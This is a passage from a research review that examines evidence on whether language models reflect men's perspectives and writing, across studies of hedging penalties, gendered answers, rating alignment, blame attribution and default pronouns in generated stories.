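How much would this penalty cost women? Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. One hedge in a 20-word answer is equivalent to 50 per 1,000 words. If that many hedges cost 0.67 points and the penalty is proportional, the average difference between women and men would cost

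$$0.67 \times \frac{22.1 - 20.3}{50} \approx 0.02 \text{ points}$$

on a five-point scale. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a large penalty for hedging need not mean a large penalty for women. The people at real risk are those who hedge a lot, and many of them are men.

Kharchenko and colleagues also tested answers that left out words like "the" and "a", as some people do when English is not their first language. Four of the seven models rated these answers significantly differently from the standard versions. Leaving out these words has no particular link to gender, so models' sensitivity to style is not limited to the ways women's writing differs from men's.

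### Do real women and men get different answers?

Rewriting prompts isolates the effect of style but reveals little about real users. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their gender. They placed each conversation before a fixed question, such as whether an employee may refuse to let an employer track their phone, and recorded how Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered. The question was worded the same way for every user, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

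In some subject areas, the answers differed significantly between women and men on more than half of the questions, far more than the 5% that chance would produce. The differences didn't consistently favour men:

- Llama 3 recommended higher starting salaries for women than for men with the same qualifications.
- Llama 3 was more likely to give women answers that favoured them in a legal dispute.
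- Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although gender was irrelevant to the rules.
- Both models were more likely to give women the answer associated with liberals on politically charged factual questions.

Even statistically significant differences could be small. The largest average salary difference between any two groups, including ethnic groups, was just over $400.

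This is good evidence that earlier conversation can change a model's answers in ways that correlate with the user's gender. But the change may not come from writing style, because people also reveal their gender through what they talk about, as when a user mentions her pregnancy. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate style from stated identity. They also measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show which gender the models understood better.

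Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, measured correctness. They first collected coding conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and hedges, and more often began with "can you", but the difference was subtle. A classifier trained on these prompts identified the user's gender in 62% of new prompts, while always guessing the more common gender would have been right for 58%. The women and men received code of similar quality and were equally satisfied with it.

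In a second study, 59 people used a model of their choice to solve programming tasks. Women's and men's solutions passed the automatic tests at similar rates. But the study had only 97 solutions, so it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

Models that reviewed the solutions approved 70.6% of women's and 62.9% of men's. One would expect the opposite if models favoured men's work, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.008 suggests. The calculation assumes that over 1,000 reviews were independent, although the models reviewed the same 97 solutions repeatedly. When Janzen and colleagues looked at each provider separately, the gap was significant only for the Llama models hosted by Groq.

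In a third study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, using adjectives about clarity and collaboration for the feminine version and about performance and efficiency for the masculine one. Some versions also introduced the user as "Sarah" or "Jack". Between 54% and 57% of the resulting programs passed the tests, with no significant difference between versions. The feminine prompts produced longer code that scored higher for maintainability, while the masculine ones produced more compact code. But the feminine prompts asked for clear code and the masculine ones for efficient code, so the models may just have been following instructions.

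### Unfamiliar style or matching register?

A model might respond differently to women's writing for two main reasons. It may have learned women's style less well because its training data contained less of it. Or it may match the register of the request (its level and kind of formality), regardless of who wrote it. Only the first explanation depends on a shortage of women's writing. A model trained on equal amounts of text by women and men could still learn that casual messages usually get casual replies.

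If unfamiliarity were the cause, the model should predict women's words less accurately, misunderstand more of their requests and write code for them that fails more often. The cloze test found no simple disadvantage for women, and the coding studies found no difference in correctness. Neither result is conclusive. The cloze test used old models, and the coding tasks were short and easy to specify, which left much less room for misunderstanding than a request about a family quarrel would.

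If the model is matching the user's register, its replies should change in style but stay just as correct, and a man who writes tentatively should get the same kind of reply as a woman who does. The experiments with names and with coding prompts fit this explanation better. Politeness did not change, so the matching is selective, perhaps because professional emails have their own conventions for politeness, however the request is worded.

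The penalty for hedging fits neither explanation well. A model that rates an interview answer isn't matching its style, and the ratings don't suggest that it misunderstood the words "I think". It has probably learned to treat confident answers as better, as many human interviewers do. Women as well as men may have written the career advice and interview guides it learned this from.

Two experiments would separate these explanations more clearly. Researchers could give models requests written in informal styles more typical of men, such as blunt messages full of slang. If those also led to less formal replies, matching register would be the better explanation. Researchers could also vary the share of training text written by women and then test comprehension, as others have done on a small scale with parsers trained on one gender's text.

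Researchers would need to test base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, because post-training may have created or strengthened the preference for confident answers. When Kharchenko and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate hedged and confident answers equally, the gap between their ratings fell from 0.55 points to 0.05.

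## Do models judge texts and conflicts as men would?

When language models rate how polite or offensive a text is, their ratings match men's and women's about equally well. When they decide who is at fault in a quarrel, they tend to favour women. Neither result is strong evidence against the claim that models judge as men do, because men and women hardly differ on most of the politeness and offensiveness ratings, and men may also favour women in quarrels.

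### How do researchers find a default perspective?

Researchers usually take texts that men and women have already rated and ask a model to rate them without telling it whose view to take. They check whether the model's ratings are closer to the men's or the women's.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eleven came in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. The study compared the models' ratings with 43,402 judgements of 7,210 texts by 971 people.

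All the ratings used a five-point scale, such as A for "not offensive at all" to E for "very offensive". Instead of taking a single answer from a model, Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They compared these probabilities with the shares of men or women who chose each letter, using the earth mover's distance (EMD). If the probabilities were piles of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, counting both how much earth has to move and how far. For a model's probabilities $p$ and a group's shares $q$ on a scale with $K$ points,

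$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j \right| \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

The similarity score $s$ is 1 if the two match exactly, and 0 if they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

One of the Reddit comments attacks old men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men, four women and Llama 3.1 70B rated how offensive it was.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
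|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The formula adds up the shares from the left and compares the running totals at A, B, C and D:

$$\text{men: } 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, \quad s = 1 - \frac{0.97}{4} \approx 0.76$$

$$\text{women: } 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, \quad s = 1 - \frac{1.45}{4} \approx 0.64$$

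Men and women gave this comment the same average rating. Llama seems to judge it more as men do only because the men's ratings clustered near the middle while the women's split. If one of the women who chose A had chosen C instead, the women's score would also have been 0.76. With so few raters, the scores are informative only when averaged over many texts.

Even an average can't reveal a lean if men and women agree. The earth mover's distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

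$$|s_{\text{men}} - s_{\text{women}}| \le \frac{\text{EMD}(q_{\text{men}}, q_{\text{women}})}{K-1}$$

The difference between a model's distance from men's ratings and its distance from women's can't be larger than the distance between the two groups' ratings. If men and women gave identical ratings, a model that had learned only from men would match both equally well.

### Do models rate politeness and offence as men do?

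Across all the texts, Occhipinti and colleagues found average gaps of less than 0.01 between the scores for men and women. On a five-point scale, that equals moving less than 4% of the probability by one step. The base models showed no clear lean either, so there is no sign that post-training hid an earlier lean towards men.

The gaps between racial groups were much larger. Base models matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.089 on average, and instruction-tuned models did so by 0.047. Part of the gap comes from the number of raters. If only one person in a group rated a text, that group's whole distribution falls on one answer, which a base model's spread-out probabilities match poorly. For example, an even spread over the five letters scores 0.5 against a single rating of A, but 1 against evenly spread ratings.

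When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the racial gap in base models disappeared, while the gap in instruction-tuned models shrank but remained. The number of raters matters much less for gender, because men and women supplied similar numbers of ratings.

The men and women in this study also rated the texts very similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ratings differed by 0.003 for offensiveness, 0.004 for politeness and 0.029 for intimacy. They could still have disagreed about particular texts, with the differences cancelling out in the averages. But on these tasks there was little overall difference between men's and women's views for a model to reproduce, so the lack of a gender gap is only weak evidence against the claim.

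Two earlier studies used the same collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings, POPQUORN. One of them, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), tested nine models. For politeness, seven of them were closer to women's ratings than to men's. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Tulu models. For offensiveness, only one model showed a significant gender difference.

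Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found no significant effect of gender on either task with GPT-4o and Claude. Both models' politeness ratings were about 0.05 points closer to women's than to men's on a scale from 1 to 5, but a gap that small could easily have been chance. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the models may favour neither gender, or that men and women may not differ systematically in their ratings.

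These studies disagree less than they appear to, mainly about whether a small gap is statistically significant. A gap of 0.05 points is about 0.01 on the similarity score, close to the limit that Occhipinti and colleagues report. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Each person who rated emails judged about 50 of them, so one unusually strict rater can affect many results. Schäfer and colleagues allowed for differences between raters. Sun and colleagues allowed only for differences between texts, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

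None of the three studies found a general lean towards men. But all three relied on POPQUORN for politeness and offensiveness, so they are much closer to one test repeated on different models than to three independent tests.

### What about subjects on which men and women disagree?

Opinion surveys cover a much wider range of subjects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the questions from 15 Pew surveys of Americans, on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and family life. They used the same similarity score to compare the models' answers with those of 60 groups. The table shows the results by sex.

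| Model | Stage | Men | Women | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.826 | 0.816 | +0.010 |
| davinci | Base | 0.790 | 0.787 | +0.003 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.813 | 0.807 | +0.006 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.814 | 0.810 | +0.004 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Post-trained | 0.801 | 0.800 | +0.001 |
| text-ada-001 | Post-trained | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.000 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | 0.712 | 0.714 | −0.002 |
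| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained | 0.763 | 0.760 | +0.003 |
| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained | 0.697 | 0.701 | −0.004 |

All four base models were slightly closer to men, while the post-trained models showed no consistent lean. This pattern is what we would expect if pretraining on men's writing produced a slant and post-training removed it, but the gaps between men and women are tiny. Even the largest, in ada, was less than a third as wide as ada's gap between people who had not finished high school (0.835) and people with postgraduate degrees (0.800). The four base models also probably learned from similar web text, so their results are not independent.

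The lean could also come from how base models spread their probability rather than from men's opinions. These models tend to spread it widely over the available answers, and a model that did so regardless of the questions' content would be closest to the group whose answers varied most. If men's answers varied slightly more than women's, that alone could produce the gaps.

An average over so many questions can also hide a large difference on one subject. The surveys had about 1,500 questions, of which 21 were about sexual harassment. If a model were closer to men by 0.1 on those 21 questions and equally close to both sexes on all the others, its overall gap would be only

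$$\frac{21}{1506} \times 0.1 \approx 0.001$$

The surveys also had 58 questions about health care and 155 about attitudes to gender. Santurkar and colleagues broke their results down by subject for political ideology, education and income, but not for sex. The published averages therefore don't show whether models' answers on harassment or health are closer to men's than to women's, though the underlying data could.

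*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments of social norms with people's. In the study, 612 volunteers rated the acceptability of 300 actions, chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. Men on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as okay (−0.38), while women rated it as bad (−1.33). Over all 300 actions, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.69 with men's and 0.73 with women's, and matched non-binary people's least well.

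*Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* compares two small models' judgements of whether 7,958 tweets were sexist with those of people. Three women and three men had judged each tweet. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their judgements correlated more with women's than with men's (0.546 and 0.520 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.563 and 0.543 for a small Gemini model). The paper suggests that women's views had more influence on how the models perceived sexism.

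That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because correlations also depend on how consistent each group is. If women agree with one another more than men do, chance affects their average less, and almost any sensible judge will match it better. In a standard statistical model,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the group's average}}$$

Llama's correlation with women was about 1.05 times its correlation with men. Since $1.05^2 \approx 1.10$, the whole gap would appear if women's average were 10% more reliable than men's. For GPT-4's judgements of social norms, the difference in reliability would have to be about 12%. These studies therefore give little reason to think that models reflect women's views, but they are better evidence that models don't lean strongly towards men's.

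### What happens when a model is told to answer as a woman?

If a model's default did lean towards men, a user might try to correct it by asking the model to answer as a woman. Researchers call this *sociodemographic prompting*, and some use it to make models stand in for human raters. Occhipinti and colleagues measured whether it works by comparing similarity scores with and without the instruction:

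$$\Delta s = s_{\text{with instruction}} - s_{\text{without instruction}}$$

Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a man slightly improved their match with men's ratings, while telling them to answer as a woman worsened their match with women's ratings. The match with women's ratings fell most for offensiveness, by 0.035. Telling the models to answer as a woman raised their average offensiveness rating by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, although women's actual ratings were only 0.003 above the average for all raters. The models apparently reproduced a stereotype that women take offence more easily.

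The models seemed to imitate men more successfully than women, which is possible evidence of a masculine default, but the advantage for men depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was instead an interview in which the model's own lines stated its gender, race, age or education, the match became worse for every group, including men.

The base models had overestimated how offensive the comments were, and most profiles lowered their ratings whichever group was named. The models improved for every group for this reason, not because they captured each group's views. Across all the models, the average politeness rating was too low, at 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so a profile that raised the ratings helped even when it moved them in the wrong direction for the group named.

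For the Reddit comment about women's bodies, a slightly higher score was misleading. When Llama answered as a woman, its match with the four women's answers rose from 0.64 to 0.67, but it gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all", which only two of the women had chosen.

Other studies also found the method unreliable. Sun and colleagues found that it sometimes helped and sometimes increased errors. In the study of sexist tweets, Llama's correlation with women's judgments fell from 0.546 to 0.345 when the prompt specified only a gender, but Gemini's barely changed.

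Schäfer and colleagues compared these instructions with "placebo" details that should make no difference, such as a star sign or a house number. These details also changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the demographic ones did, but without a consistent pattern. The researchers also reasoned that the instruction closest to a model's default should change its ratings least. By this measure, too, GPT-4o's default was no closer to men than to women. Its offensiveness ratings changed by an average of 0.18 points for a man and 0.20 for a woman, and its politeness ratings by 0.26 for a man and 0.24 for a woman.

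### Whom do models blame in a quarrel?

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post involved the poster and one other person. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

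Changing one person's gender changed the verdict in only 5 to 19% of comparisons, depending on the model, and 64 to 73% of the changed verdicts favoured the woman. The odds that a model blamed the poster were 9 to 52% lower if the poster was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high if the other person was a woman.

These multipliers sound larger than their practical effect because they apply to odds, which are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame. If a model has a 1% chance of blaming the poster, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to about 8.5%, so the model still usually finds that the poster did nothing wrong. If the chance is 50%, the same multiplier raises it to 90%. Gender therefore matters most in borderline cases. Changes that favoured women outnumbered changes that favoured men by 1.7 to 5.2% of all comparisons.

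One poster refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the extra rent and debt. All four models found him blameless when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. GPT-5 mini wrote that he was putting pressure on her career decisions.

Changing a partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse, which might itself affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about people who were not romantically involved. A female counterpart still raised the odds of blame, but only by a factor of about 2 to 4. The leniency towards female posters remained significant in three of the four models. So the kind of relationship explains only part of the effect.

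The researchers also asked the models to rate the counterpart on scales from 1 to 10. When the counterpart was a woman, the models rated her as more reasonable, more harmed, more deserving of sympathy and less responsible for the conflict. The differences were mostly between a third and half of a point. The effect of a female counterpart was stronger in conflicts about marriage and housework for GPT-5 mini and Qwen, and weaker in family conflicts for all four models.

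Making the counterpart a woman sometimes brought the models' verdicts closer to those of Reddit's users, because the models were generally lenient. Reddit's users had blamed the poster in 44% of the posts where this change led Llama to blame the poster, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict stayed the same. The treatment was still unequal, because in these cases the models didn't blame the poster for the same behaviour towards a man.

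### When is it acceptable to hurt someone?

*Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) found much larger differences in extreme dilemmas. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. When the victim was a woman, GPT-4 answered 1 in all 50 trials. When the victim was a man, its average answer was 3.34, close to the 3.61 it gave for sacrificing a person's life.

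The pattern was similar for abuse, with average ratings of 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, the gap could be due to chance (4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man). In a longer story, a bomb expert could disarm a nuclear bomb only by kidnapping an innocent person and causing extreme stress through violence. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of how acceptable this was.

| Person using violence | Male victim | Female victim |
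|---|---|---|
| Man | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Woman | 6.40 | 3.10 |

Fulgu and Capraro argue that post-training caused these differences. If GPT-4 had learned a general protectiveness towards women from human writing, they reason, it should also have objected more to torturing a woman than to torturing a man. Instead, the bias appeared for harassment and abuse, which are central to debates about gender equality. It also disappeared when they asked GPT-4 to rank the same acts directly. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 attributed many stereotypically boyish sentences to girls, and sometimes gave "diversity" as its reason.

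This explanation is plausible, but the study included no base models. Kidnapping and hurting someone to cause extreme stress amounts to torture, yet the victim's gender made a large difference in that story. "Harassing a woman" may also suggest sexual harassment more strongly than "harassing a man" does, and a model could have learned that association from ordinary text. Each result comes from asking GPT-4 the same question 20 or 50 times, which measures how consistently it answers that question but not how it judges violence in general.

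### Does favouring women mean judging as women do?

A model biased in favour of women may still judge as men do, because men may have the same bias. Psychologists coined the term "women-are-wonderful" effect for people's tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men. Sharma and colleagues relate it to benevolent sexism, which idealises women and treats them as dependent and in need of protection. A man with such attitudes might well be quicker to blame someone for upsetting a woman, and a model could learn this from his writing. It could also learn sympathy for women from women's accounts of being treated badly, or acquire it in post-training.

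To tell these explanations apart, researchers would first need to know how men and women judge the same conflicts. Let $d$ be the increase in the share of judges who blame the poster when the counterpart becomes a woman:

$$d = P(\text{blame} \mid \text{female counterpart}) - P(\text{blame} \mid \text{male counterpart})$$

Suppose $d$ were 10 percentage points among men and 2 among women. A model with a $d$ of 9 would then resemble men, even though its bias favours women. If $d$ were the same for both genders, we could not tell from the model's bias whose viewpoint it had learned. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the models with men and women separately, and neither did Fulgu and Capraro.

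The best subjects for such a test are those on which men and women are known to differ. Research cited by Bender and colleagues found that men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, and they may also differ over disputes about pain, medical treatment or the care of children and elderly parents. The politeness of office emails is a much less promising subject. If base models matched men's judgements of harassment more closely than women's, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim than any ratings collected so far.

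## Do models assume that a person is male?

When language models assign a gender to a character whose gender is unstated, they usually choose male. In English they often avoid choosing by writing "it" or repeating a noun, while in French they mostly follow the grammatical rule that the masculine can refer to people of any gender. But people also tend to assume that a character is male, and there is little evidence that this tendency is much stronger in men's writing than in women's.

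### How close is "person" to "man"?

The best-known evidence comes from web text rather than chatbots. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used embeddings like those in the podcast study, but for single words. A program calculates each word's embedding from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. For example, "scientist" and "researcher" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, while "scientist" and "instead" have one of 0.04. The embeddings came from 630 billion words collected in May 2017 by Common Crawl, the main source of GPT-3's training text.

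Bailey and colleagues listed 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", 36 for men and 38 for women. For each word $p$ on the first list, they compared its average similarity to the other two lists, $M$ and $F$:

$$\text{lean}(p) = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{m \in M}\cos(p,m) \;-\; \frac{1}{38}\sum_{f \in F}\cos(p,f)$$

On average, words for people were more similar to words for men than to words for women, by 0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference is small for the scale, but similarities varied little from word to word, so the effect size was medium ($d$ = 0.47). The association of science with men and the arts with women is much stronger ($d$ = 1.24).

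The same lean toward men appeared, more weakly, in 538 words for personality traits ($d$ = 0.29) and 252 verbs for what people do ($d$ = 0.26). Words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "gentle", than to masculine ones, such as "forceful", whereas words for men were about equally close to both.

Bailey and colleagues checked whether the masculine generic, the long-standing use of "he" and "man" for people in general, could explain this lean toward men. The lean remained when they removed such words from their lists, but the embeddings still came from text that contained the generic uses. If writers often put "he" near "person", and also near "guy", then "person" and "guy" will have similar embeddings even when "he" is on neither list. The check weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

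They also found that words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in this text. So the cause can't be that the text mentions men more often overall, although men could still dominate particular contexts where writers often use words like "individual" and "person", such as news about officials.

Embeddings of this kind represent a word the same way in every sentence, whereas a modern language model represents it differently depending on the context. The study is therefore better evidence about what people wrote on the web up to 2017 than about how a current assistant behaves.

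### What gender is a talking bear?

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six assistant models to write up to three more sentences of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and arrives there. The researchers varied the animal (seven kinds), the destination (a river, farm, kitchen or store) and the amount of randomness, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal. Its results matched the researchers' labels in about 95% of the 200 stories they checked by hand.

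The comparison comes from a survey in *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), by the data-journalism site The Pudding. In it, 1,327 people continued almost the same story without knowing that the survey was about gender. The last column of the table leaves out the neutral stories.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of characters with a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
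| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The models differ too much to be described as having a single masculine default. GPT-5.1 made the animal male almost six times as often as Olmo 3 did, and more often than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Changing the randomness or the destination made much less difference.

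Finkley and colleagues report that the models were a sixth as likely as people to create a female animal. But the people's stories were all set at a river, while only some of the models' were. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the characters were male and 2.8% were female. On this fairer comparison, the models wrote about a fifth as many female characters as people did, and somewhat fewer male ones.

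How often the models made an animal male depended heavily on the kind of animal. Across all the models, dogs were male in 67% of stories, while birds were neutral in 96%. Bears were male in 62% of stories, and only eight of the 3,400 bears were female.

Cats were different, making up 53% of all the female characters. About 8% of the stories about cats had a female cat, but 82% of cats were neutral, so roughly 44% of those with a gender were female, compared with about 34% in the survey. The models' default is therefore not uniformly masculine, and their stories follow the stereotype of cats as feminine more closely than people's stories do.

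### Does neutral language remove women?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording to counteract known gender bias in their models, and argue that this wording hides the masculine default instead of correcting it. A parent who asks for several animal stories will read about many animals called "it", a fair number of males and almost no females.

In the river stories, models used neutral wording most often for the animals most likely to have been female. Birds and cats are among the few animals that are more often female than male in popular children's books, according to The Pudding. Models left birds without a gender 99% of the time and cats 89%, while people did so 64% and 53% of the time. Dogs are usually male in children's books, and models left them without a gender less often than people did.

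The comparison between models is evidence against the idea that neutral wording is what removes women. If it were, the most neutral models should have the fewest female characters. Mistral fits that pattern, but Olmo 3 was the most neutral of all and had the second-highest share of female characters. Gemini and GPT-5.1 were the least neutral and still had very few.

Neutral wording also can't account for the whole shortage. Suppose the models had started from the characters people invented and made the same fraction of males and females neutral, until 34.4% of the river animals had a gender. The result would have been

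$$39.8 \times \frac{34.4}{53.2} \approx 26\% \text{ male}, \qquad 13.4 \times \frac{34.4}{53.2} \approx 9\% \text{ female}$$

The actual figures were 32% and 3%, so the models either disproportionately replaced female characters with neutral ones or had a stronger tendency to choose male characters to begin with.

There is a good case for neutral wording in other tasks, such as summarising a report about an unnamed surgeon. "The surgeon" is accurate, whereas either "he" or "she" would be invented. Finkley and colleagues welcome inclusive language, including language that recognises non-binary people, but they point out that the models almost never used "they" for an animal, and that "it" hardly makes anyone more visible. They recommend that developers spread genders more evenly across fictional characters. That seems right for fiction, where the writer has to invent details anyway, but it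 would be a mistake to apply the rule to summaries.

Post-training may have caused the neutral wording, but this is unconfirmed. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh explains that most of these models are proprietary, so outsiders "can only poke at them from the outside". Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers have published its base model and training data. If its base model wrote "he" where the post-trained version writes "it", the neutral wording would probably come from post-training and the masculine default from pretraining.

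### When grammar makes the masculine neutral

In French, a mixed group of students is *les étudiants*, the same form used for a group of men. French also uses the masculine for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. These *masculine generics* affect what readers imagine. In research led by the psychologist Pascal Gygax, French and German speakers tended to picture men when they read such plurals, even for jobs they associated with women. English speakers, whose nouns don't mark gender this way, pictured men or women according to the job's stereotype.

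Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, counted masculine generics in the French answers of six fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They used ordinary requests and removed those about specific men. When the request had no masculine generic, 28% of answers contained one; when it did, 79% of answers contained one. Part of that difference arises because a model asked about *les étudiants* will probably repeat the term.

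The 28% figure understates the default because many answers didn't mention people at all. Among those that did, about 70 to 75% contained a masculine generic. The rate was similar in two collections of answers by French speakers.

Masculine generics made up a slightly smaller share of all the nouns for people in the models' answers (54 to 59%) than in the human ones (61 and 65%). Inclusive forms, such as *vendeur(euse)* for a salesperson of either gender, made up less than 1% in every case.

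On this evidence, the models write French much as French speakers do. Doyen and Todirascu don't give the genders of the people in their comparison. One group was Wikipedia users, who may have been mostly men. But women who write standard French also use the masculine *les étudiants* for a mixed group. If both genders follow this rule, a model would learn it from men's or women's writing.

### Thirty languages and a vacuum cleaner

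*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in 30 European languages. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender, and each pair is linked to one of 16 stereotypes. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, a plain-language account from the University of Edinburgh, gives an example for the stereotype that women are neat. To say "I vacuumed", a Polish man writes *odkurzyłem* and a Polish woman writes *odkurzyłam*. In English, where the verb is the same for both, the test adds "he said" or "she said".

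For each pair, Rowe and colleagues compared the typical probability per token that the model gave to the masculine version, $p_m$, and the feminine version, $p_f$:

$$r = \frac{p_m}{p_m + p_f}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model assigns both versions the same probability. The average score over equal numbers of masculine and feminine stereotypes estimates the model's masculine default, and the distance between a subject's score and that average measures the stereotype. If a model's default were 0.6 and it scored 0.45 on sentences about neatness, its stereotype about neatness would lean towards women by 0.15.

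The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional leaders. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. Larger models had stronger stereotypes than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably less stereotyped than base models, so post-training neither created nor removed these patterns.

These results describe what remains after subtracting the masculine default. Rowe and colleagues attribute the default to masculine forms being more common in the training text and often needing fewer tokens. The difference in tokens comes from how software splits words into pieces, not from anyone's opinions.

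The first cause could depend directly on who wrote the text. In Polish, past-tense verbs show the writer's gender when people write about themselves. If men wrote most of the first-person Polish in the training data, a model would learn that "I" is usually a man, even if men and women had identical views about everyone else. English has no equivalent, because a verb like "vacuumed" has the same form whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

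Researchers could also estimate the gender imbalance among authors by counting masculine and feminine first-person verbs in Polish web text, although they would have to allow for fictional narrators and quoted speech.

### Younger women, older men

Assumptions about gender can also affect other details that a model invents. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Half the résumés had women's names and half had men's, and the researchers matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age.

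On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. American census data show no clear age difference between working women and men.

Guilbeault and colleagues also requested 2,700 résumés without giving a name or a gender. The applicants in these résumés were older than the women and younger than the men. If the model had assumed that every unnamed applicant was a man, their ages should have matched the men's. This is some evidence that the model doesn't always assume a job applicant is a man, though it may have invented men for some of these résumés and women for others.

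The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It rated older applicants higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years, the difference adds up to a little over one point, which could still matter if an employer ranked many similar applicants. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

The same link between women and youth appeared in nine older language models and in about 1.4 million online images and videos. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly an occupation or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it tended to be associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

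Guilbeault and colleagues ask whether this is because men contribute most of the text on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and suggest that a more balanced mix of contributors might help. They leave the question open, but some of their own data suggest another explanation. Using celebrities' real ages, they found that the women pictured on IMDb, a film and television database, were 6.5 years younger on average than the men. A woman writing about these actors would give the same ages as a man would, so the distortion here comes from who becomes famous and at what age, rather than from who writes about them.

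### Is the default weaker in women's writing?

An excess of text about men would explain most of these results at least as well as an excess of text by men. A model trained mostly on stories about male bears will predict that the next bear is male, whoever wrote the stories. In the roughly 300 popular children's books that The Pudding examined, male animals outnumber female ones by two to one. Women contribute to this imbalance too. For example, their news stories are also mostly about men.

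Men may be more likely than women to write as if the typical person were male. Bailey and colleagues cite psychological research in which men were especially likely to treat their own gender as typical, and they ask whether men might have produced most of the lean toward men in web text. They think this somewhat unlikely, because they found almost the same lean in embeddings trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, and they presume that men wrote an even larger share of those texts.

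That presumption is doubtful. By Elsevier's count, women's share of active researchers is about twice the share of Common Crawl that Kuntz and Silva attributed to women. If the biomedical text had more women authors than the web, the similar lean would still suggest that authorship matters little. But the two collections differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't settle the question.

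The few studies of human writing that bear on authors' gender give mixed results:

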